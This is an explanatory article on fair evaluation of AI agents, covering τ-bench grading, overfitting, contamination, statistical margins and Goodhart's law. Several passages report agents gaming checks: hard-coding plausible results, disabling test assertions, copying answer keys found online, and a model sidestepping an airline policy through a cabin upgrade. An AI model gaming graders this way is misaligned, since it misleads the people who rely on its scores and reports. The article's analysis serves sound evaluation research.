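# Evaluating general and specialized AI agents: fairness, gaming and overfitting to benchmarks

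## Narrow and general agents, and what a fair evaluation requires

An AI agent is a language model together with the code and tools that let it act over many steps in an environment such as a web browser, a code repository or an airline's booking system. Developers build specialized agents for one kind of work and general agents for work that isn't specified in advance. To compare agents, researchers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt, and the percentage scores appear in papers, product announcements and public leaderboards. Readers take these scores as evidence of how an agent will perform on other tasks in other settings. Researchers disagree about how far to trust that inference, and whether to trust it less for general agents than for specialized ones.

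The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses accomplishing tasks independently for a user, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. An agent's score always measures the language model together with the prompts, tools, memory and control loop around it. This surrounding code is called the scaffold, or the "agent harness" in some papers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness working together.

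### A flight change, from prompt to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service work with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The airline section is a good example because its parts are easy to tell apart.

Suppose a customer with a basic-economy ticket wants a different flight. Before the conversation starts, a program called the evaluation harness loads a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. It gives the agent a written airline policy and thirteen tools, six of which can change the database. It also starts a second language model to play the customer. Instructions hidden from the agent specify who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. Yao and colleagues revised these instructions over repeated trial runs until each task had only one correct final database state.

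When the customer's first message arrives, the agent looks up the reservation. The policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights, so the agent has to refuse to make one. In the paper's illustration, it then offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The episode ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. At each turn, the benchmark's reference agent may send a message or call a tool, but not both. Rules like these make up the protocol, which includes the tool names, the message format, and how a task begins and ends.

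Now the grader takes over. In τ-bench the grader is a program that makes two checks. It compares the final database with the goal state that an annotator wrote down, and it looks for any required pieces of information in the agent's messages. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

r = r_action × r_output

An agent therefore fails if it announces a booking it never made, and passes if it makes the right booking, even after a muddled conversation. Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 may not be enough to establish success. An agent could process a return without the customer confirmation that the policy requires and still earn the point.

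The main score is the average reward over all tasks. Since a model's output varies from run to run, the benchmark also has a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all of k independent trials succeed. If c of n trials at a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks and about 35% of airline tasks on a single try. Its pass^8 score on the retail tasks was only about 25%.

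### Breadth of the agent and breadth of the test

A specialized agent has a scaffold or training designed for one task or domain. A general agent is supposed to work unchanged in environments its builders did not prepare it for. A benchmark can also be narrow or broad, whether the agent it tests is specialized or general.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides two of the four combinations. In the project, known as HAL, the team ran nine models on nine benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, requires agents to reproduce the computations in published research papers. The scaffold CORE-Agent has prompts written for that job, which makes it a specialized agent on a narrow test. The team also ran a general agent on narrow tests. They wrote a "generalist" scaffold with all-purpose tools and prompts, and used the same set-up on CORE-Bench Hard,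 τ-bench's airline tasks and a set of software bug fixes.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) cites Exgentic as an example of a general agent on a broad test. In that study, Bandel and colleagues compared five agent architectures and five models across six benchmarks, without tailoring how the agents solved tasks to each environment. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) describe the remaining combination, a specialized agent on a broader test, in *AI Agents That Matter*. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on clones of six websites, can be read as a test of web work in general. When Kapoor and colleagues examined its leaderboard, the top agent was STeP, whose developers had hand-written policies for the benchmark's specific tasks.

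A collection of benchmarks can cover many domains without testing whether any single agent is general. HAL spans coding, web navigation, science and customer service, but most of its scaffolds run on only one benchmark, so its results mostly show how well specialized agents perform in their own domains.

The 2024 paper sorts benchmarks into four levels of generality and sets a requirement at each level for the holdout, the test material that benchmark developers keep from anyone who builds or tunes an agent. The more general the intended agent, the more the paper requires the holdout to differ from what agent developers have seen.

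| Level | What the benchmark is meant to cover | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task, with no change in the kind of item (US grade-school maths problems) | More items of the same kind |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions (booking a flight, even after the website changes its layout) | Items that differ from the familiar ones in likely ways |
| Domain-general | Any task within a domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks |
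| General-purpose | Several domains with the same agent, such as web browsing and robotics | Whole domains |

In the flight-change example, a first-level holdout would contain new customers under the same airline policy. A second-level holdout might include revised baggage rules or renamed tools. A domain-general holdout would need customer-service jobs that the developers had never seen, such as tracing lost luggage, and a general-purpose one would need tasks outside customer service. Kapoor and colleagues often could not tell which level a benchmark's creators had in mind, including for WebArena, and most of the 17 benchmarks they surveyed had no holdout of the appropriate kind. They were also unsure whether anyone needs general-purpose benchmarks, since a set of domain-general ones might be enough.

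*Ready For General Agents?*, a post on the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, grades generality by the evaluation set-up rather than the tasks. Its lowest level tests skills such as arithmetic or tool calling with plain text prompts. The second puts an agent into one interactive domain, as τ-bench does. The third is a shared harness in which evaluators can swap models, and the fourth is a shared protocol, such as a command line, open to any agent that can use it. The fifth, which the post describes as missing, would let any agent enter any environment through the agent's native way of interacting. A benchmark that covers many subjects can still rank low on this scale if it admits only one design of agent. The post places HAL at the third level, saying that it does not let the same agent run across benchmarks, which seems a little strict given that the generalist scaffold ran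 on three. Exgentic, which uses wrappers to connect existing agents to existing benchmarks, looks like an attempt at the fifth.

### Three things "fair" can mean

People who call an evaluation unfair may mean different things. The most familiar complaint is that conditions were unequal because one agent had better tools, a larger budget or a more lenient grader. Equal conditions are hard to arrange even within one benchmark. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), τ-bench comes with four scaffolds that treat the same error differently. If the model writes a badly formed tool call, one scaffold ends the episode immediately and another tolerates the error. Two models that ran on different scaffolds therefore took different tests, even though both results are reported as τ-bench scores.

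The simulated customer can also differ. Yao and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 as the customer. In the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports using Claude Opus 4.1 as the customer on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and adding prompt text aimed at Claude's known failure modes. Comparisons based only on accuracy can also omit large differences in cost. On one web benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that two agents whose accuracy differed by two percentage points cost $171 and $1,577, a ninefold gap.

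A second meaning concerns the claim someone draws from the score. Researchers call this construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. A score of 35% on fifty airline tasks supports a modest claim about those tasks under that policy. It is weaker evidence about customer service as a whole, and almost no evidence about agents in offices generally. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide the requirement into two conditions, either of which can fail without the other. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent actually succeeded.

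Fairness can also mean that nobody can raise the score without doing the task better. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) holds that tasks and scoring must measure what the evaluator intended and resist subversion by the model being tested. It considers this especially hard with agents, because an agent that can run code or access the internet has many more unintended ways to get a good score.

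A test can satisfy one of these demands and fail another, as τ-bench does. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returns empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for the GPT-4o agent. In some tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing also produces. Both agents faced the same tasks and the same grader, so conditions were equal, but the developers of the GPT-4o agent could have gained three points by making it return empty responses. The size of the problem depends on the mix of tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that an empty run satisfies only 5 of 115 retail tasks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) identifies the refusal tasks in τ²-bench as the ones where scoring the outcome and scoring the behaviour give different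 results.

The flight change can also go wrong in the other direction, when the grader marks down a capable agent. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 read the airline's policy closely and discovered ways around it. Basic-economy passengers may not change flights, but they may upgrade to a cabin whose passengers can, so the model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. On other occasions it cancelled the ticket and booked a new one, much as the agent proposes to do in Yao and colleagues' example of good conduct. The grader recorded failures because the expected answer was a refusal.

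Anthropic then corrected a number of task and grading errors, these loopholes among them, and reported scores on both versions:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The first two models tie on the original tasks but are ten points apart on the corrected ones. Sonnet 4.5's seven-point lead over Opus 4.1 disappears after the corrections. Results from a company that tests its own models on its own corrections deserve some caution, but Anthropic gained no advantage from this and advised against using the airline section to compare models.

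Later repairs have not resolved the problem. The next release, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, according to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026). The maintainers rewrote customer instructions and expected answers but left the policy text unchanged. As a result, two tasks under the same clause now have opposite correct answers, with the workaround permitted in one and refused in the other. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, still reports that τ-bench contains unsolvable tasks and tasks whose correct answer is not uniquely determined.

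### Overfitting, gaming, shortcuts and contamination

People often use these words interchangeably to mean that a score is too high, but the words refer to different problems, and the remedy depends on which problem is present.

Overfitting, whether intended or not, is a gain on the benchmark that does not carry over to the wider set of tasks the benchmark represents. For WebArena tasks that involve a Reddit user's profile, STeP adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's base address. This works on WebArena's clone of Reddit, but it breaks if the site changes its addresses and is useless on a website with a different structure. STeP scored 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. Kapoor and colleagues note that its developers had a different aim, which was to compose policies for a fixed list of tasks, and that the design makes sense for that aim. It would also suit someone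 who runs only those six websites. The design counts as overfitting only when a reader takes 35.8% as a measure of how well the agent handles the web in general.

A shortcut is a rule that earns points without the ability being tested, such as the address trick or the empty response. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the extreme case, a lookup table containing every answer, could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. They class overfitting as a type of shortcut. It seems better to separate the two, because a researcher can find a shortcut by reading an agent's code or logs but can detect overfitting only by comparing scores on two sets of tasks.

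Some shortcuts also work on held-out tasks. An empty response would pass any new airline task whose correct answer is a refusal, even if the developers had kept that task secret. Benchmark-wide shortcuts like this one depend on a regularity in the protocol, in this case that an episode with no actions is still graded and can earn full marks.

Gaming means raising the score by some method other than doing the task better. A developer can do this, and so can the agent during the test. In HAL's logs, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that hard-coded plausible-looking results so that their programs would pass the checks. NIST's examples of "grader gaming" include models that crashed a server with a generic flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular weakness, and models that disabled the assertions in a coding test. By the definition above, the cabin-upgrade trick did not game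 the benchmark, because it lowered the model's score.

Contamination occurs when test tasks or their answers reach the model through its training data or through a search during the test. HAL's logs contain eight cases in which agents working on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, came across the official answers online, either in the published dataset or in a paper.

A scaffold can also leak test tasks to an agent. A scaffold in τ-bench's official repository included worked examples for the agent to imitate, some of which were tasks from the test. The HAL team discovered this only after paying for a full round of evaluations, and the results were removed in December 2025, according to the leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline*. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to cheat. Kapoor and colleagues had warned a year earlier that this kind of leakage is more serious than leakage into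 training data, because a developer can program knowledge of the test directly into an agent, whereas a model is only exposed to it somewhere in its training text.

One event can fall under several of these headings. An agent that finds the answer key online and copies from it is gaming the test with contaminated information, and its score will not carry over to tasks without a published key. Testing the agent on new tasks would expose this, but it would not fix a grader that gives credit for empty answers.

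### What evidence could settle

"Are general agents harder to evaluate fairly than specialized ones?" is too large to test in one piece. It breaks down into narrower questions, each of which some experiment or audit could answer:

- When people or automated tools tune an agent to a narrow benchmark, how much of the gain remains on fresh tasks of the same kind, and how much on tasks of another kind?
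- Does a broader benchmark reduce that loss, or does tuning drift towards benchmark-wide shortcuts?
- With the same model, the same budget and the same tasks, does a general agent score below a specialized one, and does the order change when evaluators change the protocol?
- Does an agent's average over several domains predict its performance in a domain outside the average?
- Which changes to a benchmark's design measurably reduce gaming and overfitting, and what do they cost?

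## Why a narrow target is easier to overfit and to game, in theory

The simplest way to overfit a public benchmark is with a lookup table, a program that matches each task by its wording and returns a stored answer. A 200-row table can score 100% on a benchmark of 200 tasks, but it fails any task it has no row for. For a benchmark like τ-bench, where the agent has to act, each row would hold a list of tool calls and a message to send. Kapoor and colleagues note that agent benchmarks typically have only a few hundred tasks, so a complete table would be short.

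Anyone who read the code would notice a bare lookup table. Partial ones are harder to spot, such as a hint in the prompt that happens to help with three particular tasks, or a worked example copied from the test. Each entry raises the score a little without improving the agent's performance elsewhere. An entry that fixes one failed task adds half a percentage point on a 200-task benchmark, but only 0.005 points on a 20,000-task benchmark, where few developers would bother to add it.

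### Selection by luck

Scores can also overstate ability when nobody has stored any answers. Take 100 agents with a true score of 50%, meaning that each would pass half of a very large pool of similar tasks. Each takes a test of 200 tasks from that pool. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a test score and the true score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

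If the agents' results are independent, the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring agent should score about 59%. On a new set of 200 tasks, its expected score is 50%.

The arithmetic is the same if the 100 agents are versions of one agent. A developer who tries 100 prompts that make no real difference and publishes the best result will report a gain of nine points. That gain is overfitting, even though the agent did score nine points higher on those 200 tasks.

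Statisticians can limit how large the gap gets. Hoeffding's inequality covers a single candidate: the chance that its score on n independent tasks misses its true score by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The union bound then adds up these chances for all N candidates. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, give the result as

P(at least one gap exceeds ε) ≤ 2N·exp(−2ε²n)

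Now set the right-hand side equal to d, the chance of error that the evaluator will accept, and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2N/d) / (2n) )

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the bound in this form. With probability at least 1 − d, all N test scores lie within ε of the true scores. For d = 0.05, the margins in percentage points are:

| Candidates (N) | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
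|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 28.8 | 14.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 32.6 | 16.3 | 5.1 |

These margins are worst-case guarantees, so the 14.4 points for 100 candidates are more than the nine points that luck typically produces. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends only on that number's logarithm. On 200 tasks, going from one candidate to a thousand widens the margin from 9.6 points to 16.3. The number of tasks has a larger effect, and quadrupling it halves the margin.

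The formula does not depend on subject matter, so fifty tasks from fifty professions give the same margin as fifty tasks about airline tickets, as long as each set is a random sample from the pool of tasks that the claim is about.

### When each score guides the next attempt

The bound holds only for candidates fixed before anyone saw a score. Agent developers usually run the agent, look at the result, change the prompt and run it again. The second version then depends on the test tasks through the first score, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

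Suppose a leaderboard reports exact scores on 200 secret yes/no questions. A contestant submits any set of answers and then changes one answer at a time. The score rises if the change was right and falls if it was wrong, so after 200 changes the contestant can rebuild the lookup table from the scores alone. The contestant then scores 100% but would get about 50% on new questions, a gap of about 50 points. For 201 candidates fixed in advance, the formula gives a margin of 15 points.

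Blum and Hardt describe an attack that makes faster progress at the start. The contestant submits k random sets of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote on each question. The sets kept are right slightly more often than chance on the leaderboard's questions, and the vote combines these small advantages. The resulting bias is of the order of √(k/n), compared with an error of the order of √(log k / n) for candidates fixed in advance. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the attack's bias by ten and the error for fixed candidates by about 1.7.

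Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them for the public leaderboard. The public score kept improving under the standard scoring method of Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, but the same answers did no better than coin flips on the other 8,000 labels.

Developers who keep whatever raised the score also select on noise, even if they aren't trying to attack the benchmark. A public agent benchmark gives them more information than a contestant gets from a total score alone, because they can read the log of each failed task and write a fix for it.

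Real competitions seldom go this badly. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions and found that the leading entries did slightly worse on the public portion of the test than on the private one, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that popular benchmarks have stayed informative through years of reuse, and suggests that this is because competing models are similar. If 100 agents pass and fail nearly the same tasks, choosing the top scorer rewards luck much less than it would if the agents were independent. Bertran and colleagues suspect that successful strategies can also be described in very few words, which leaves little room to encode the quirks of a test set.

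This record is reassuring about classifiers tested on thousands of items, but it is weaker evidence about agents tested on 50 or 200 public tasks, where developers can program a fix for each task.

### Goodhart's law

Selection by luck can happen without anyone trying to game a benchmark, but leaderboards add a motive to game it, because a high position brings attention and customers. The standard warning is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, cites it among the usual objections to benchmarks, as a caution against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement.

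Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that can make the measure in the adage fail, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. All four can affect an agent benchmark. In the "regressional" kind, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so choosing the highest score also selects for whatever makes them differ, such as luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It describes this kind as the easiest to correct, because Bayesian statistics can discount a surprising score. If true scores vary around 50% with the same 3.5-point spread as the measurement error, the best estimate of the true score of an agent that scored 59% is 54.5%.

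The "extremal" kind, in which the relation between measure and goal changes at the extremes, can't be discounted in the same way. Among agents whose builders never looked at a benchmark, the higher scorer is probably more capable, but after months of tuning, the top scorer may be partly a lookup table. "Causal" failures occur when someone raises the measure directly without advancing the goal, as with STeP's address rule for Reddit profiles. The "adversarial" kind is deliberate gaming.

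El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between measure and goal, especially on how often that gap takes extreme values, with long tails making the strong form more likely. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, find that dropping the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails.

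A percentage score has a ceiling, so these theorems apply to benchmarks only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because sampling luck on 200 tasks rarely adds more than ten points, while a flaw in the grader can add fifty. Anyone who searches for the highest score will eventually find such a flaw if one exists.

### Effort moves to the measured part of the job

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test results. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A bonus for one task leads the worker to put more effort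 into it and less into the others.

The same thing can happen to an agent developer who has 100 hours to split between a benchmark's airline tasks and customer-service jobs that no benchmark covers. Suppose quality in each area equals the square root of the hours spent on it, so that returns diminish, and users value both areas equally.

| What the developer works for | Hours (measured / unmeasured) | Measured quality | Unmeasured quality | Total value to users |
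|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users only | 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Users and score in equal parts | 80 / 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| Score only | 100 / 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

From the top row to the bottom, the benchmark score rises by 41% and the value to users falls by 29%. Someone who sees only the score will think the agent has improved. Nobody has cheated, and the agent is better at airline tasks.

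The middle row uses a formula from Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their preprint applies the model to an AI agent under training, but the algebra works for its developer too. Quality has N dimensions, and the grader covers only K of them. The weight that drives effort on a dimension is

- λr + (1 − λ)w if the grader covers it
- (1 − λ)w if it does not

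Here w is the dimension's value to users and r is its weight in the score. λ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the score, rather than the users' interest, drives behaviour. The table's middle row sets w and r to 1 and λ to one half. Wang and Huang prove that whenever K is smaller than N and λ is above zero, total value is below the maximum attainable. If all dimensions respond to effort in the same way, those the score doesn't cover always get too little.

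They present this as inevitable for any optimized agent, which is more than the model can carry. It treats each dimension as a separate place to put effort, and they concede that the loss shrinks when work on a covered dimension also improves an uncovered one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's original is more informative here. With one measured and one unmeasured task, the numerator of their formula for the best rate of pay on the measured task is

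B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ describes how effort on one task changes the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ describes how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, possibly to zero. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus. Similarly, teaching an agent to recover from failed tool calls on airline tasks probably helps it on other tasks too, but teaching it the fare rules does not. Whether a narrow benchmark is a good target therefore depends on which kind of work raises the score fastest, and theory can't predict which kind that will be.

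Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best bonus can be zero even when a good measure exists. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful. If careless work makes the whole job worthless, and the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage, the contract should contain no bonus for punctuality. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this lesson to AI, where rewarding only what one can measure may make the unmeasured part worse. But benchmark organizers can't remove the bonus as the homeowner can, because they don't control the publicity and sales that come with first place.

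The measured work in the teacher's and the builder's cases is worth something, but the effort that goes into gaming a score may be worth nothing to anyone. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models machine-learning contests in which contestants divide their effort between creative work, which the organizer values, and mechanical work, which only inflates the measured result and which AI has made easy. The paper finds that contestants put too much effort into the mechanical work.

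### Why a wider range of tasks should help

A shortcut that fits one kind of task pays only on tasks of that kind. Suppose a trick raises the pass rate by 40 points on one family of tasks and does nothing for the others. STeP's address rule is of this type. On a benchmark with m families of equal weight, the trick raises the average by 40/m points:

- with 5 families, by 8 points
- with 20 families, by 2 points
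- with 50 families, by 0.8 points

A real improvement that adds 2 points in every family raises the average by 2 points, however many families there are. If a trick that adds 40 points in one family takes the same amount of work, it raises the average more than the improvement does only when there are fewer than 20 families. A developer would need ten separate tricks of this size to gain 8 points on the 50-family benchmark.

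The argument depends on how much effort each trick takes. If AI makes mechanical work easy, as *Performance Manipulation* assumes, a developer might produce fifty tricks. Variety makes gaming take more effort, but it can't guarantee that the effort will always be too much to be worthwhile.

Uncertainty about the tasks strengthens the argument. If the organizers draw a few task families at random from a large pool and announce them only afterwards, a developer has to prepare for the whole pool. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) cites a similar idea from the economics of contracts, where Ederer and colleagues studied how randomizing the pay scheme could stop workers from drifting towards whatever takes little effort and is easy to measure. In the paper's own model, people exploit the classification rules to look better than they are, and randomizing the order of the tests never helps.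 Random draws therefore seem more promising against misdirected effort than against an agent that has found a loophole in the rules.

Variety also reduces the effect of luck on scores when tasks come from templates. Suppose 200 tasks are variations on 20 templates, and an agent that passes one variation nearly always passes the rest. The test then contains about 20 independent tasks, and the standard error for an agent with a true score of 50% is 11 points, instead of the 3.5 it would be with 200 independent tasks. Replacing the variations with unrelated tasks lowers the error without making the benchmark longer.

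### Flaws that tasks share

All of this assumes that each shortcut works in only one family, but some work across the whole benchmark. Suppose a test covers 50 domains, and every episode ends with the agent writing a result file, which the same program compares with a stored answer. An agent that can open the folder of stored answers gains in all 50 domains. If a shortcut adds 30 points in every family, it adds 30 points to the average, however many families there are.

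Broadening the benchmark can increase the incentive to exploit a protocol flaw that all its domains share. Each trick that fits a single domain then adds less to the overall score, while exploiting the shared flaw adds as much as before. Experiments would be needed to show whether developers or automated tuning programs actually shift toward exploiting such flaws.

Breadth can also outrun the grader. Wang and Huang argue that an agent with T tools has at least

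T + α × T(T − 1)/2

dimensions of quality: one for the correct use of each tool, and one for each pair of tools that interact. The constant α is the share of pairs that do. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluator who can afford five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55 in the first case and 500 of the 5,050 in the second. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share covered falls towards zero.

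The count seems too pessimistic, since it gives a trivial interaction between two tools the same importance as a wrong payment. An evaluator could miss 90% of the dimensions and still check most of what users care about. Wang and Huang also reject the idea that one overall score could cover everything, because a single number is a single dimension of feedback. This fits poorly with their own model, where the agent responds to one weighted sum over all the covered dimensions. The final database check in τ-bench gives only pass or fail, but it catches any mistake that leaves a wrong record, whichever tools caused it. Still, someone who adds tools and domains to a benchmark but keeps the old grader should expect to miss more.

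### Is a narrow benchmark always easy to game?

Few tasks are narrower than the sliding puzzle with 15 numbered tiles on a four-by-four board. An agent moves the tiles through a tool, and a program scrambles a new board for every attempt. The grader keeps its own copy of the board, replays the agent's moves and checks whether the tiles end up in order.

A lookup table would need a row for each of about 10 trillion solvable positions. Luck hardly matters either, because boards are easy to generate, and with 100,000 of them the margin for 1,000 candidates is 0.7 points. If each version of the agent gets new boards after its developer finishes it, earlier scores contain no information about those boards, and the bound for fixed candidates applies again. The agent can't change the result by editing a file, because the grader uses its own copy.

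A developer could give the agent a standard puzzle-solving algorithm and score 100%. This would not be overfitting, because the agent would solve any board it was given. The score would be correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the agent is good at planning in general. New boards are a sufficient holdout for the narrow claim that the agent can solve this puzzle, and the scrambling program can generate an unlimited number of them.

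Wang and Huang allow for such exceptions, since their result does not apply when the grader covers every dimension of quality. They consider this possible in formal verification, where a program checks a mathematical proof, but unrealistic for general AI. The puzzle is an exception only if reaching the right position is all that matters. If users also want short solutions, a grader that checks only the final position misses part of what they want.

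A broad benchmark can fail where the puzzle succeeds. Twenty domains with ten public tasks each make 200 tasks, and a table with 200 rows scores 100% on them. "Narrow" is often shorthand for several properties that a benchmark can have separately:

| Property | What can go wrong | Does adding domains help? |
|---|---|---|
| Few tasks | Selection by luck | Only if it adds independent tasks |
| Public, fixed tasks | Lookup tables and fixes for single tasks | Only by making the table longer |
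| Incomplete grader | Effort leaves what the grader misses, or goes into exploiting it | Only if the new domains don't share the gap |
| Narrow scope | Gains don't carry over to other kinds of task | Yes, for the kinds it adds |

The airline section of τ-bench has all four. It would still have the first three if its 50 tasks came from 50 industries and the grader worked as it does now. Narrow scope can make those three easier to fix, because one kind of task needs only one program to generate new instances and one set of rules to check them. A benchmark with 50 domains needs 50 of each for the same protection. For many kinds of office work, nobody knows how to write a complete set of rules.

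## Why breadth makes a score harder to interpret, in theory

Hoeffding's margin of 9.6 points for one agent on 200 tasks assumes that the tasks are a random sample from the pool the claim is about. An airline could meet that condition by drawing 200 requests at random from last month's calls. Nobody has a similar record of everything people might ask a general agent to do, so the designers of a broad benchmark must choose its tasks another way.

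### No population to sample from

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that designers of "general" benchmarks choose tasks unsystematically, and they call the resulting collections of tasks "samples of convenience". They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to hold everything in the world. Its rooms include one for carrots and one for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

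One of Raji and colleagues' cases is GLUE, a benchmark of general language understanding. Its creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and dropped those with licensing problems, complex formats or too little room for improvement. Half of the eight tasks that Raji and colleagues list are inference tasks, and none explores pragmatics, the part of language that depends on context. They accept that a high score shows a model can do all of these tasks, but deny that this amounts to understanding language.

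Even a very large dataset can still represent the world unevenly. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took 45% of its images from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues therefore propose reserving benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks instead of expanding them to cover more. They would study broader abilities by other means, such as audits, error analysis and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

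They were writing about collections of text and images, but agents also differ in their tools and environments, so a general agent benchmark has even more to cover. Their complaint that benchmarks are finite and specific also applies to narrow benchmarks such as τ-bench, whose 50 airline tasks were written by hand. But an airline with a log of real calls could replace those tasks with a representative sample of those calls.

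Claims about general agents are also hard to compare without an agreed list of domains. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, describe three agents whose developers all claim they generalize. One handles household objects in various indoor settings, another does similar work indoors and outdoors, and the third does travel, shopping and information tasks on the web. Zhang and colleagues suggest using an existing industry classification, such as the North American Industry Classification System, and stating which industries an agent performs well in. Everyone would then use the same list, but it wouldn't show how often people need an agent's help in each industry.

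*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, took a more modest approach. Its team first wrote a taxonomy, then chose 16 core scenarios from it and listed important evaluations that were still missing. Readers can at least see what was left out, though they can't tell from the score how a model would perform on it.

### Ten domains are a sample of ten

Even with a complete list of domains, the number of tasks would be a poor guide to precision. Suppose that an agent's true score varies between domains with a standard deviation of 20 points. If evaluators pick ten domains at random and measure each one perfectly, the standard error of the average over all domains is still

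20 / √10 ≈ 6.3 points

More tasks in the same domains can't reduce this error, because it comes from the choice of domains. The 20 points are an assumption, but a plausible one, since the GPT-4o agent's retail and airline scores on τ-bench were 26 points apart even though both sections test customer service.

With a fixed budget, evaluators also have to decide how many domains to spread their tasks across. If 200 tasks are divided evenly among D domains and an agent's average true score is 50%, the expected squared error of its overall average is 400/D from the choice of domains plus 10.5 from luck on the tasks.

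| Domains | Tasks in each | Error of the average over all domains | Error within a domain where the true score is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| 40 | 5 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 | 50.0 |

A benchmark that covers one domain measures that domain well but gives almost no information about average performance across all domains. Splitting 200 tasks between ten domains, instead of using them all in one, reduces the error of the average to 7.1 points but raises the error within each domain from 3.5 to 11.2 points. Someone who only wants an agent to book travel would learn more from a benchmark with only travel tasks.

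The 400/D term puts general agents at a disadvantage. The developer of a specialized agent makes a claim about one domain, so the term doesn't apply. The developer of a general agent can avoid it only by claiming less. If each benchmark counts as one domain, the error from the choice of domains is 8.2 points for Exgentic, which covers six benchmarks, and 6.7 for HAL, which covers nine. Both figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes a random draw and both teams chose from benchmarks that already existed.

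### Weights decide the ranking

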